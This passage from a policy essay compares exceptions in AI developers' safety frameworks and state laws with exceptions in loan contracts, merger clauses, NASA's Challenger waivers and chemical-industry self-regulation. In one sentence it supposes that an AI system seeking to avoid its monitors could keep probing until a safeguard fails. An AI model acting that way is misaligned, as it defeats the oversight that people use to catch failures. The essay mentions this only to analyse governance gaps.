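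The exemption came back in weaker forms. The EPA allowed companies that exceeded a limit during a malfunction to avoid financial penalties if they could show they had acted properly. In 2014, the same court rejected this defence in a case about cement plants, because Congress had left judges to decide penalties in private lawsuits. The following year, the EPA told 36 states to remove similar exceptions from their own air quality plans. The court partly overturned that order in 2024. It found that the EPA had not shown that every rule in a state's plan had to apply continuously, so some exemptions could remain.

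For some industries, the EPA sets separate duties for difficult periods, which is better than a complete exemption or a limit they can't meet. Power plants, for example, may have to burn cleaner fuel while they start up. They don't have to meet their normal limit during that time, but an inspector can check that they burned the required fuel. The interim measures in Anthropic's old policy were similar, although the company itself judged whether they were good enough.

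Gaps in protection could be more dangerous in AI than in air pollution because, unlike a gas, a hacker can keep trying until a safeguard fails. An AI system that seeks to avoid its monitors might do the same. Yet OpenAI's framework lets work continue while staff review a failing safeguard.

The exemption for hazardous pollutants was struck down because the law contained a definite word and let outsiders ask a court to apply it. A safety policy could easily copy the word. For instance, OpenAI could promise to run its most capable models only while their monitoring works. Outsiders would still need a way to learn of a failure, and someone other than OpenAI would need to decide whether it had broken the promise.

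## Exceptions in loan contracts, mergers and safety waivers

Lenders have good reason to study exceptions, because a bad one can cost them their money. When a heavily indebted company takes out a large loan, it usually accepts covenants, which limit what it may do until it repays. It may have to promise not to borrow more, sell important assets or pledge the same property to someone else. The contract lists exceptions to each limit. A basket permits an action up to a certain amount, so a company with a $100 million debt basket can borrow another $100 million without asking its lenders. A carve-out exempts a whole type of action, such as borrowing that ranks behind the existing loan.

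These exceptions save borrowers and lenders trouble. Many investors may own parts of a single loan, and a retailer that wants to open a shop abroad can't easily wait for them all to vote on it.

### How J.Crew moved its trademarks

In 2011, two private equity firms bought the clothing retailer J.Crew for $3.1 billion, about half of it borrowed. By 2016, J.Crew owed more than $1.5 billion in secured loans, backed by almost everything it owned, including its brand. It also owed over $540 million on riskier notes that had no claim on specific property, and unpaid interest kept adding to that debt. J.Crew wanted to offer the noteholders something in exchange for their notes but had nothing left to pledge.

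J.Crew's loan agreement ran to over 87,000 words. The section on investments alone listed 21 classes of permitted investments and contained 32 cross-references to other sections, according to Ayotte and Scully's *J. Crew, Nine West, and the Complexities of Financial Distress* (2021). J.Crew combined three of these permissions. The table follows the reconstruction by the law firm King & Spalding in *How Did They Do It?* and leaves out provisions that could raise the two caps.

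| Permission | Cap | What it allowed on its own |
|---|---|---|
| General basket | $100 million | Investments in anything, including companies the covenants didn't cover |
| Intercompany basket | $150 million | Investments in subsidiaries that had not guaranteed the loan but still had to obey the covenants |
| Pass-through | None | Such a subsidiary could reinvest what it had received through permitted investments |

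A firm hired by J.Crew valued the company's trademarks at $347 million. On 5 December 2016, J.Crew transferred a 72% share of them, worth $250 million, to a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. This transfer used up both capped baskets. The Cayman company still had to obey the covenants, but the pass-through let it invest the trademarks in an "unrestricted" subsidiary. The covenants did not cover that subsidiary, so it could pledge the trademarks to new lenders. A later licence agreement published by Law Insider lists five transfers in the chain.

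Without the pass-through, J.Crew could have moved only $100 million of trademarks this far. Ayotte and Scully think the company probably negotiated that permission for the modest purpose of investing in foreign businesses without triggering American taxes. A lender who read the permissions one at a time would have found two caps and what looked like a technical tax provision.

Bank of America, which managed the loan as the lenders' agent, could have objected but instead agreed to release their claim on the trademarks. Ayotte and Scully suggest that it may have worried about losing future business from companies owned by private equity firms. Some lenders later replaced the bank as agent, but by then they had to undo a transfer that it had approved on their behalf.

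PacerMonitor's *J. Crew Asks N.Y. Court to Rule on Multistep Intellectual Property Transfer* reports that Covenant Review, a research firm, also questioned whether several steps could justify a transfer that the contract would not have allowed in one. J.Crew sued first, asking a court to declare the transfer valid. Before the court ruled, the company offered to repay $150 million of the loan in full, pay more interest and tighten the covenants if the lenders dropped the dispute. If a majority accepted, lenders who refused would get no early repayment and would lose the right to sue. Lenders holding 88% of the loans accepted, according to King & Spalding. J.Crew still went bankrupt in 2020.

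CreditSights' *LME Webinar Episode 2 Drop Downs* (2025) describes later loans that allow unlimited investment in any subsidiary that obeys the covenants and also contain a pass-through. Together, these two permissions can remove a cap by allowing potentially unlimited transfers to companies outside the covenants.

King & Spalding recommend a cap on the total. For example, a loan contract might bar the unrestricted subsidiaries from together holding more than 5% of the group's assets, whichever permissions the company uses to move assets to them. The lenders then don't have to foresee every way of moving assets. An AI developer could write a similar rule that no provision of its policy, including those on trusted users and interim measures, allows a model above a threshold to run without a named safeguard.

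### Counting the exceptions in 1,240 loans

Exceptions like J.Crew's are common. *Weak Credit Covenants* (Ivashina and Vallee, 2020) examined 1,240 American credit agreements from 2011 to 2016, using data that a firm extracted from the agreements with software and manual checks. Of these agreements, 92% restricted pledging assets and 87% restricted new debt. But 96% had at least one basket, and the average agreement had 79 carve-outs. Of the agreements that restricted new debt, 92% still allowed some.

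Many of the baskets were large, and those for new debt allowed borrowing of more than 2.3 times EBITDA, a measure of a company's yearly operating earnings, on average. When the loans began, 56% of borrowers in this market owed more than five times their EBITDA, a level that worries regulators. That share would have risen to 72% if every borrower had used its debt baskets in full.

The researchers then used J.Crew to test whether the number of exceptions mattered. They ranked other companies' loans by how many exceptions they contained and followed prices for about 30 days around June 2017, when J.Crew began asking its lenders to approve the deal. J.Crew's loans lost around ten percentage points. Other companies' loans with the most exceptions lost about half a point, while those with the fewest showed no such fall. Shares of companies whose loans had many exceptions rose relative to the market.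 One would expect this pattern if investors had just learned that exceptions could move value from lenders to owners.

This is some of the best evidence that accumulated exceptions weaken a commitment, but it has limits. The count gives harmless and dangerous carve-outs the same weight, and a borrower can't always use every exception together. The share prices of companies with many baskets, as opposed to carve-outs, did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The test also measures how investors reacted to the number of exceptions, not which combinations are dangerous. A count is little help in judging a single contract, but across hundreds of loans it helped predict which ones investors would mark down.

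Lenders did charge more for weaker contracts. The quarter of loans with the most exceptions had interest rates over 0.4 percentage points higher than the quarter with the fewest. The average margin over the benchmark rate across the whole sample was 2.66 points. Ivashina and Vallee could not tell whether the extra interest was enough, but they took the price falls after J.Crew as a sign that lenders had charged too little. The abstract of the later journal version of *Weak Credit Covenants* is more cautious. It says the clauses "qualify" covenants and no longer mentions borrowers exploiting complexity.

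### Earnings that enlarge the exceptions

A definition can also make a basket bigger. Many loan limits are multiples of EBITDA as the contract defines it. The average agreement in Ivashina and Vallée's sample allowed twelve adjustments to the standard measure. Many are add-backs, which let a company add items to EBITDA, such as savings it expects from a merger but hasn't yet made.

Koeppel (2026), a lawyer summarizing S&P's research in *EBITDA Addbacks in M&A*, puts add-backs at 29% of adjusted earnings in the average sale. At that rate, a company that earns $71 million reports adjusted earnings of $100 million. If a basket lets it borrow one year's adjusted earnings, it can borrow 41% more than its actual earnings would allow, with no change to the basket. *EBITDA Addbacks*, an academic paper, notes that S&P has raised the same concern, since many baskets depend on EBITDA.

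Companies often miss their projected earnings. S&P Global (2022) found that about 70% of companies with deals from 2018 missed their targets by at least 25% over the next two years. The median shortfall was 38% in the first year and 39% in the second. The pandemic can explain part of the second-year shortfall but hardly the first-year one. BNN Bloomberg's *Fake EBITDA Masks Risk in Debt-Laden Companies* reports that 93% of companies with low credit ratings fell short in the first year for acquisitions announced in 2017, and 97% for those announced in 2019.

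These figures compare results with the companies' whole forecasts, so they don't show how much of each miss came from add-backs and how much from other causes, such as falling sales. S&P Global described a moderate improvement in accuracy in 2024, but according to Koeppel's summary, only 8% of companies beat their projections in the first year. Forecasts that miss so consistently in one direction are probably biased, and the people who make them benefit when they are high.

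An AI developer also sets the measures that decide which of its commitments apply, such as a forecast of what a model will be able to do. A borrower can loosen its loan terms by overstating its earnings, but a developer could be biased toward understating a model's ability, because that would loosen its commitments. Investors can check a borrower's forecast against its accounts a year later. Outsiders have no comparable accounts for a model, although incidents like the one at Hugging Face sometimes show that an estimate was too low.

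### What lenders closed and what they left open

Buccola and Nini (2024), in *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions*, read more than 600 loan contracts signed between January 2016 and June 2022 to see whether lenders had insisted on better contracts, as one might expect if exceptions harm them. A dropdown is the manoeuvre J.Crew used. In an uptier, a borrower offers a bare majority of its lenders new debt that ranks ahead of the old loan, in return for their votes to allow it. The remaining lenders then rank behind the new debt without having agreed to it. The mattress company Serta Simmons completed the first such deal in June 2020.

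Lenders reacted quickly to the Serta deal. Before it, about 40% of contracts contained terms that blocked uptiers, mostly by accident. Two years later, about 85% did. The share of contracts that specifically required every lender to agree before a loan could lose its rank rose from about 10% to about 70%.

They did much less about J.Crew's manoeuvre. About half of contracts allowed unrestricted subsidiaries both before the J.Crew deal and at the end of the period, and the baskets didn't shrink. Clauses against such transfers became more common only in the second half of 2020, after several more companies had moved their intellectual property.

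Buccola and Nini conclude that the market can remove a harmful exception quickly, so one that survives after it becomes widely known probably has some value. For example, a growing business line may be easier to finance separately. Ivashina and Vallée interpreted exceptions as options that lenders had underpriced. The two views are compatible if lenders misjudged the J.Crew exception in 2016, learned what it could do and then accepted it at a better price. Lenders' slower response to intellectual property also suggests that they sometimes need several losses before they change a standard term.

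Courts have also begun to limit these exceptions. By early 2024, no court had ruled on the basic legality of a dropdown, because the disputes had always settled. But on December 31, 2024, a federal appeals court rejected Serta's claim that its exchange fell under the exception for an "open market purchase".

Lenders have the most power before they sign, when the borrower urgently needs their money. Octus' *US Leveraged Loans Pushback Debut Tracker* found that investors won changes to important covenants in 59% of the American loans it followed in the first half of 2026, and in 83% of those that financed leveraged buyouts. People who live with the risk from an AI model have no similar leverage, because the developer never needs their consent.

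### Mergers: exceptions that keep the buyer in

Merger contracts show that a long list of exceptions can make a promise firmer. A buyer often signs months before it takes over a company, and the business may collapse in between. The contract therefore includes an exception to the promise to buy, which lets the buyer leave if the company suffers a material adverse change, roughly a severe and lasting loss of value.

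The clause usually has exceptions. The buyer typically can't withdraw because of a recession, a change in the law, a war or trouble across the whole industry. These exceptions have exceptions too, most often for events that hurt the target much more than its rivals. Suppose a recession cuts a hotel chain's profit by 40% after a buyer has agreed to acquire it. If rival chains lose about as much, the buyer must still complete the purchase, but if they lose only 10%, the buyer may be able to withdraw.

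Each exception added to the clause leaves the buyer fewer grounds for leaving the deal, so a contract with twenty exceptions may bind the buyer more tightly than one with five. In J.Crew's loan, however, each added exception gave the borrower more freedom. Anyone counting exceptions therefore has to check which party each one releases.

Denis and Macias (2013), in *Material Adverse Change Clauses and Acquisition Dynamics*, studied how material adverse change clauses affected takeovers of American public companies. They traced 69% of terminated deals and 80% of renegotiated ones to material adverse changes. Renegotiation often changed the price substantially, so the clause mattered even when the buyer didn't withdraw. When a contract had fewer exceptions to the clause, the target's shares traded further below the offer price before completion, which suggests that investors thought the deal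 less certain. Buyers also offered higher premiums in those deals, which is consistent with their paying for a broader right to withdraw, although riskier targets could differ in other ways too.

A Delaware court applied all the layers of such a clause in *Akorn v. Fresenius* in 2018. Fresenius, a German company, had agreed in April 2017 to buy the American drug maker Akorn for about $4.3 billion. Akorn's EBITDA then fell by 55% over the year. Akorn argued that the whole industry was struggling, which the contract treated as the buyer's risk. The judge found that the main causes were specific to Akorn, including new competitors for its most important products, and that any industry-wide trouble had hurt Akorn disproportionately. He also found that Akorn's quality-control data were so unreliable that fixing the problem would cost about $900 million, or 21% of the company's value. He ruled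 that Fresenius could leave the deal, the first time a Delaware court had let a buyer out of a merger because of a material adverse change. The state's supreme court upheld the decision that December.

The exceptions made the dispute easier to decide because they assigned each kind of risk to one side. The judge could ask what had caused the fall and whether rivals had suffered as much, and accounts and sales figures helped to answer both questions. The exceptions did not define how large a loss had to be, so the judge decided that from the circumstances, without setting a fixed percentage. "Material" is about as vague as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimise", but a court that neither side controls decides what "material" means.

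Even when one clause is carefully written, a party may be able to leave a contract under another. In 2020, a Delaware court ruled that an exception for calamities covered the pandemic, so the buyer of fifteen luxury hotels could not rely on a material adverse change to withdraw. The buyer was still able to leave the $5.8 billion deal because the seller had promised to run the hotels as usual until the sale, but closed some of them and cut back operations at the others.

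### Challenger: a waiver for every flight

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986 because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. All seven people on board died. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, were meant to seal each joint. NASA had seen damage to these rings as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981.

After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through the main ring in one joint and damaged the backup. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, responded in July with a launch constraint. Under NASA's rules, a constraint on so critical a part barred a launch until staff had fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to believe that it would not occur on the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, waived the constraint for every flight that followed. Six shuttles came back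 safely before Challenger. (The joint that failed on Challenger was of a different design from the one damaged in April, but it relied on the same kind of paired rings.)

The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, concluded in 1986 that the waivers appeared to have compromised flight safety. The senior officials who approved launches had not known about the constraint or the waivers. NASA had no system that required every level of management to consider waivers, so Marshall could grant one without review by higher levels. Headquarters did receive a detailed briefing on the rings in August 1985, and the Commission thought this should have been enough to stop the next flight.

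Nobody had properly combined the evidence from all the flights, either. The night before Challenger took off at 36°F (2°C), engineers discussed the flights with damaged rings and saw no clear link with temperature. When the Commission added the flights without damage, it found that rings had been damaged on four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above and on every colder launch.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She disputed that managers had knowingly broken the rules. Engineers would find unexpected damage, test how much material an O-ring could lose and still seal, and conclude that the risk was acceptable. When they found worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted, so the standard moved from no damage to damage within a calculated margin. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance,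 and the waivers were part of it because they were an official procedure that staff followed openly.

Vaughan's account explains how competent people can each make a defensible decision and together produce a dangerous result. It explains the final months less convincingly, because some people had not accepted the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned his managers in July 1985 that a failure could cost lives. He and his colleagues argued against the launch the night before, and the company's managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents, complained that Vaughan's explanation replaced power with culture. His criticism seems fair for the night before the launch, when schedule pressure and rank strongly influenced the decision, but power alone doesn't explain why so many engineers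 had accepted the damage over the previous four years.

AI developers could drift in a similar way if staff accept one slightly worse test result after another because the last one did no harm. However, NASA recovered the boosters after each flight and could measure the damage, while a model that comes close to causing harm may leave no such trace. NASA also flew much the same hardware each time, whereas a new model can differ so much from its predecessor that the predecessor's safe record is little evidence of the new model's safety. For both reasons, an uneventful history is even weaker evidence of safety for an AI developer than it was for NASA.

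### Responsible Care: promises without penalties

The American chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main trade association had to adopt codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. The programme had little need for written exceptions because, in its early years, companies reported their own progress without outside checks and the association did not expel members that fell behind.

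King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other American chemical companies, using a public register of the toxic releases that factories must report. They adjusted for each chemical's toxicity and each factory's size and type. Companies that polluted more than others of their kind were more likely to join, and members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

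The study can't settle why, because companies chose whether to join. Those that expected trouble with their emissions may have joined for that reason and then improved slowly whatever the programme did. But the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that public promises and peer pressure would be enough. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit penalties.

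Later work partly qualifies this. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the companies' choice to join. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants. In a companion study, however, they found that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds, possibly because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on its neighbours. If so, AI developers may keep promises to prevent theft of their models more reliably than promises to prevent harm to strangers.

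Responsible Care covered well over a hundred companies, and a member could benefit from the industry's improved reputation while doing little itself. By contrast, there are only a few leading AI developers, and each publishes its own policy, so it is easier to blame one for a broken promise. But King and Lenox could find the problem only because the law required factories to report their emissions in a common form, and nobody publishes a comparable register for AI safeguards.

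### Who could refuse, who kept count and who paid

The cases differ most in who was able to stop an exception and what that person or group stood to lose.

| Case | Who could refuse an exception | Who saw the running total | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.Crew's loan | Lenders before signing; later their agent or a court | Apparently nobody until J.Crew's advisers combined the permissions | The secured lenders |
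| Merger clauses | The other company, then a court | Lawyers on both sides | The side to which the contract assigned the risk |
| Booster seals | The manager who granted the waivers; senior officials, had they known of them | Marshall and Morton Thiokol staff, in part | The crew |
| Responsible Care | In practice, nobody | Government and the public, through emissions data | Mostly people near the plants |
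| AI safety policies | Company leaders, and for some decisions the board | Company staff, in part | Potentially the public |

Exceptions worked best in mergers, where an opponent with money at stake could refuse and an independent judge could decide who was right. J.Crew's lenders also had money at stake, but the agent that could have refused for them stood to lose little if the transfer went ahead. The position of OpenAI's advisory group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is similar to that agent's, since they assess risks to the public while working for the company, though they would also be affected by any disaster and may care a great deal about preventing one.

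An even bigger difference between AI developers and borrowers is how easily they can change their commitments. J.Crew needed a majority of its lenders to amend its contract and had to pay for their votes, while a developer needs only its own board's approval. Lenders can also charge a higher rate for a loose contract, spread their money across many borrowers and sue for their losses. The public can't set a price for the risk it accepts or diversify that risk. Damages could compensate some victims of a limited accident, but the worst harms these policies describe could exceed what any developer could pay.

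## Notice, outside review and law as limits on exceptions

AI developers usually need nobody else's permission to use an exception, just as the NASA manager needed none to waive the launch constraint. However, a developer may now have to announce what it has done, persuade people outside its management, let outsiders inspect its reasoning or answer to a court. Few of these checks let anyone else block the exception before the model is in use.

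### Notice and approval inside the company

OpenAI must announce lowered safeguards and Anthropic must publish policy changes, which gives employees, customers and officials a chance to object. But neither requirement guarantees them time to object before a release, when an objection is most useful.

Anthropic's policy also allows it to keep some violations private. If the company confirms a staff report of a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell its board and "may" tell the public, but isn't required to.

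Approval is a stronger check. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a Risk Report if an argument from marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead. The Trust is more independent than the board. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they lose no money if a launch is late, and Anthropic designed the Trust to choose a majority of the board.

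Executives can avoid this check by treating the argument as minor, but the policy already contains a better trigger. It requires a report to compare Anthropic with its rivals if the industry's total risk is high and the decision rests even "partly" on marginal risk. Anthropic could require the Trust's approval for every such report. Executives could then avoid the Trust only by leaving the argument out of the report entirely, which a reviewer could notice more easily than a major argument presented as minor. Each of these reports would be delayed briefly while the Trust reviewed it.

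### Outside review of Risk Reports

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. A complete report on its most powerful model would therefore need no review, and neither would a heavily redacted report on a model just below the capability threshold. The first gap is defensible, since outsiders can judge a report that leaves out nothing important. The second is more worrying because Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

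Executives have less control over the other condition, because either the board or the Trust can declare a report significantly redacted even if the executives disagree. The Trust can also request a review when neither condition holds, and it must approve the reviewers. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

The review can come too late to affect a decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the executives may already have approved the report, and the model may have been in use for weeks. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust look at a report, but hasn't promised this.

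Anthropic has arranged more review than its policy requires. For a pilot in 2025, it gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and let the reviewers interview key employees. The policy provides for a yearly outside check of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic will still largely be "grading its own homework", and suggest that it help create the independent review organisations it says are missing. A promise to hire them would show demand for their work.

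### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access as its staff. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every leading company admit them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* says they would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how models are trained.

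Six METR employees started this work at Anthropic in October. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains the last restriction as a precaution against leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it.

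METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Less trusted evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

None of this lets METR stop a release. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which works under an agreement with the company.

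The evaluators can still make hidden exits more expensive. Tern Labs, the invented company from earlier, chose to read an unclear test generously because, with a 50% chance of discovery, this cost an average of $4 million, while keeping its filter cost $5 million. If evaluators raise the chance of discovery to 80%, the average cost of the generous reading rises to $5.8 million, so Tern keeps the filter, as it would at any chance above two-thirds. An evaluator without a veto can therefore change Tern's decision, provided that Tern expects the evaluator to notice and the public to care.

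Six evaluators may be too few to notice enough. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capabilities. Others worry about the evaluators' independence. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. thezvi calls the original commitment excellent but thinks both companies have fallen short of giving full employee-like access.

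### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law for developers of the most capable models. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework has to cover their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards, how they judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and what leads them to update it. The law doesn't specify how strict any of this must be.

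A developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework. Anthropic's own rule requires it to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect. Under either rule, a company can loosen a requirement and use the looser version at once.

Only California's attorney general can seek the law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation. One such fine wouldn't persuade Tern to keep a $5 million filter, so the state would have to prove several violations. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which may matter more for exits that leave no public record. The law firm Jenner & Block noted in *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) that the attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Without such staff, the state would struggle to judge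 whether a company had applied its framework correctly.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what the company's framework said. The final law omits this ban.

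Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. How much they limit exceptions will depend on what auditors must check. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its framework would catch a skipped test but would have to accept a loose exception that the developer used correctly.

The European Union regulates a company's decisions more closely. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Signatories must set criteria in advance for when a risk is acceptable and may proceed only if it is. They also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and a report on each model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.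 It can also overrule a company by requiring it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, though probably only after the model's release.

The Code's own exceptions let a developer do less testing, and skip outside evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable. The new model must raise no materially different dangers, score at most negligibly higher on quick capability tests, and have no known feature likely to increase the risk. This saves work on minor updates, but it relies on quick tests to show whether a model needs thorough testing.

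A comparison like this could let risk rise in small steps, as it does when each developer measures its model against the latest release. The Code guards against that in two ways. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, so a developer shouldn't be able to build a long chain of lightly tested models. The developer must also know the reference model's design and safeguards well, which rules out most rivals' models. A second exception lets a developer go without outside evaluators if it searched early and found no qualified ones. That is reasonable while there are few evaluators, provided the search is genuine.

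### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check its controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge.

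The committee could be useful because the auditors would report to directors as well as to the executives whose decisions they examine. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The accord also has no penalties.

The accord's test for auditors is also weak. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors are to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". A safeguard that a company had deliberately weakened would pass this test, because it would be operating as the company intended. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law.

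### When the law enforces the company's own exceptions

SB 53 is enforceable but has a similar problem. It requires a company to follow its own framework, so it also permits the exceptions in that framework. OpenAI's framework, for example, includes a lowering clause, and a company with such a clause could use it and still comply with the law.

The law may also encourage developers to make vague commitments. Suppose that Tern promises in its framework that its filter will block 95% of dangerous test requests, while its rival Gull promises "appropriate" filtering. Both filters block 90%. Tern has broken the law and Gull probably hasn't, although their filters protect the public equally well. Tern's lawyers would have good reason to suggest Gull's wording for the next version.

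A company can also write a separate document for the regulator. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as proof that the company will, if necessary, write one submission for the law and another "for real". Anthropic has a decent reason for the split. The Responsible Scaling Policy concerns threats to human survival or global stability, while California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But the split makes it harder to argue that SB 53 requires Anthropic to keep the promises in its better-known policy.

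California's attorney general appears to have announced no decision on the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, so no official has yet accepted or rejected OpenAI's reading of its own text, and it is still unclear how the state will handle an ambiguous promise.

The Midas Project, which had made that complaint, made another in September 2026. OpenAI had committed in its Frontier Governance Framework to giving each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian account of reporting by Fortune, says The Midas Project found no such levels for GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI replied that it complies with the law. It had assessed both models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no separate category for loss of control.

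OpenAI may have examined the danger thoroughly under other headings. But a company with two frameworks can point to the second when critics say it neglected the first, and readers can't easily tell which one it has promised to follow. A legislature could fix this by treating every published safety promise as part of the legal framework. That would discourage companies from giving the state a looser framework than the one they show the public, but it would also punish them for publishing ambitious goals, so they might stop publishing them.

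When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it relied on older, more general laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists two grounds, the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. The main press accounts mention no separate claim under SB 53, though the Unfair Competition Law covers many kinds of unlawful conduct.

The first ground depends partly on what OpenAI had promised. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company's safety assurances deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins on that ground, developers may conclude that they should promise less. The nuisance claim is less likely to have this effect because it concerns danger to the public, and a company can't avoid it by writing an exception into its own policy. The state argues that the potential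 harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders, OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53, and 400,000 would cost $1 billion, so the total penalty depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation.

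The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seems to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This argument resembles the comparisons in competitor clauses and has the same weakness, since the danger remains even if other companies also create it.

California has also had trouble getting information. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the state's complaint, which describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says its efforts have been extensive and transparent. If a state with subpoena powers can't learn how a company used its discretion, ordinary readers of a safety policy are unlikely to find out.

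### Five ways to limit particular exits

Each of these proposals works against some exits and leaves others open.

| Proposal | Exit it limits | Effect on speed in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Lowered safeguards, interim measures | None at first; work may stop when the limit expires |
| Fixed risk baseline | Arguments from marginal risk | None, but may rule out a useful release |
| Public register | Hidden exceptions and generous readings | Almost none if the entry can follow the decision |
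| Delay before amendments take effect | Rewriting a rule to avoid it | Serious, unless there is a faster route |
| Outside decision-maker | Biased judgement and interpretation | Hours to weeks, depending on staffing |

A time limit on a lowered safeguard, like the one in the EU's budget rules, is a weak check if the same person grants every renewal, as happened with NASA's launch constraint. So a developer should have somebody else decide on renewals, such as the Trust at Anthropic. This would require repeated reviews, and a service might have to shut down if a reviewer is late.

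If risk is measured against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, a developer can't justify a release by arguing that one more dangerous model adds little. But a fixed baseline can also block a release that would hardly change anything. The measurement also gets harder each year, because a trial needs volunteers who work without modern AI, and people who use AI every day may no longer work as they did in 2023.

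The third proposal is a register that lists each exception a developer uses, with the date, the reason, the person who approved it and the date it ends. Anthropic already does part of this in its Risk Reports, which must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in earlier reports, including temporary ones. But the reports appear every three to six months, and Anthropic decides what is noteworthy. Requiring every entry to appear within a week would be more useful and would not delay anything in an emergency. A detailed list could help attackers, so the full version might go only to evaluators and officials while the public sees a summary. Exceptions may also go unrecorded if staff interpret a vague word loosely and don't recognise that they have used one.

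Developers can now abandon a promise by amending their policy, so abandoning one is never harder than making an amendment. Delaying when amendments take effect would limit this option. If Tern's filter will be ready in 40 days and an amendment takes 60 days to come into force, Tern gains nothing by amending. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before activating it. With a 60-day delay, the company would have had to protect against the newly excluded insiders, or hold back Claude Opus 4, for about seven more weeks.

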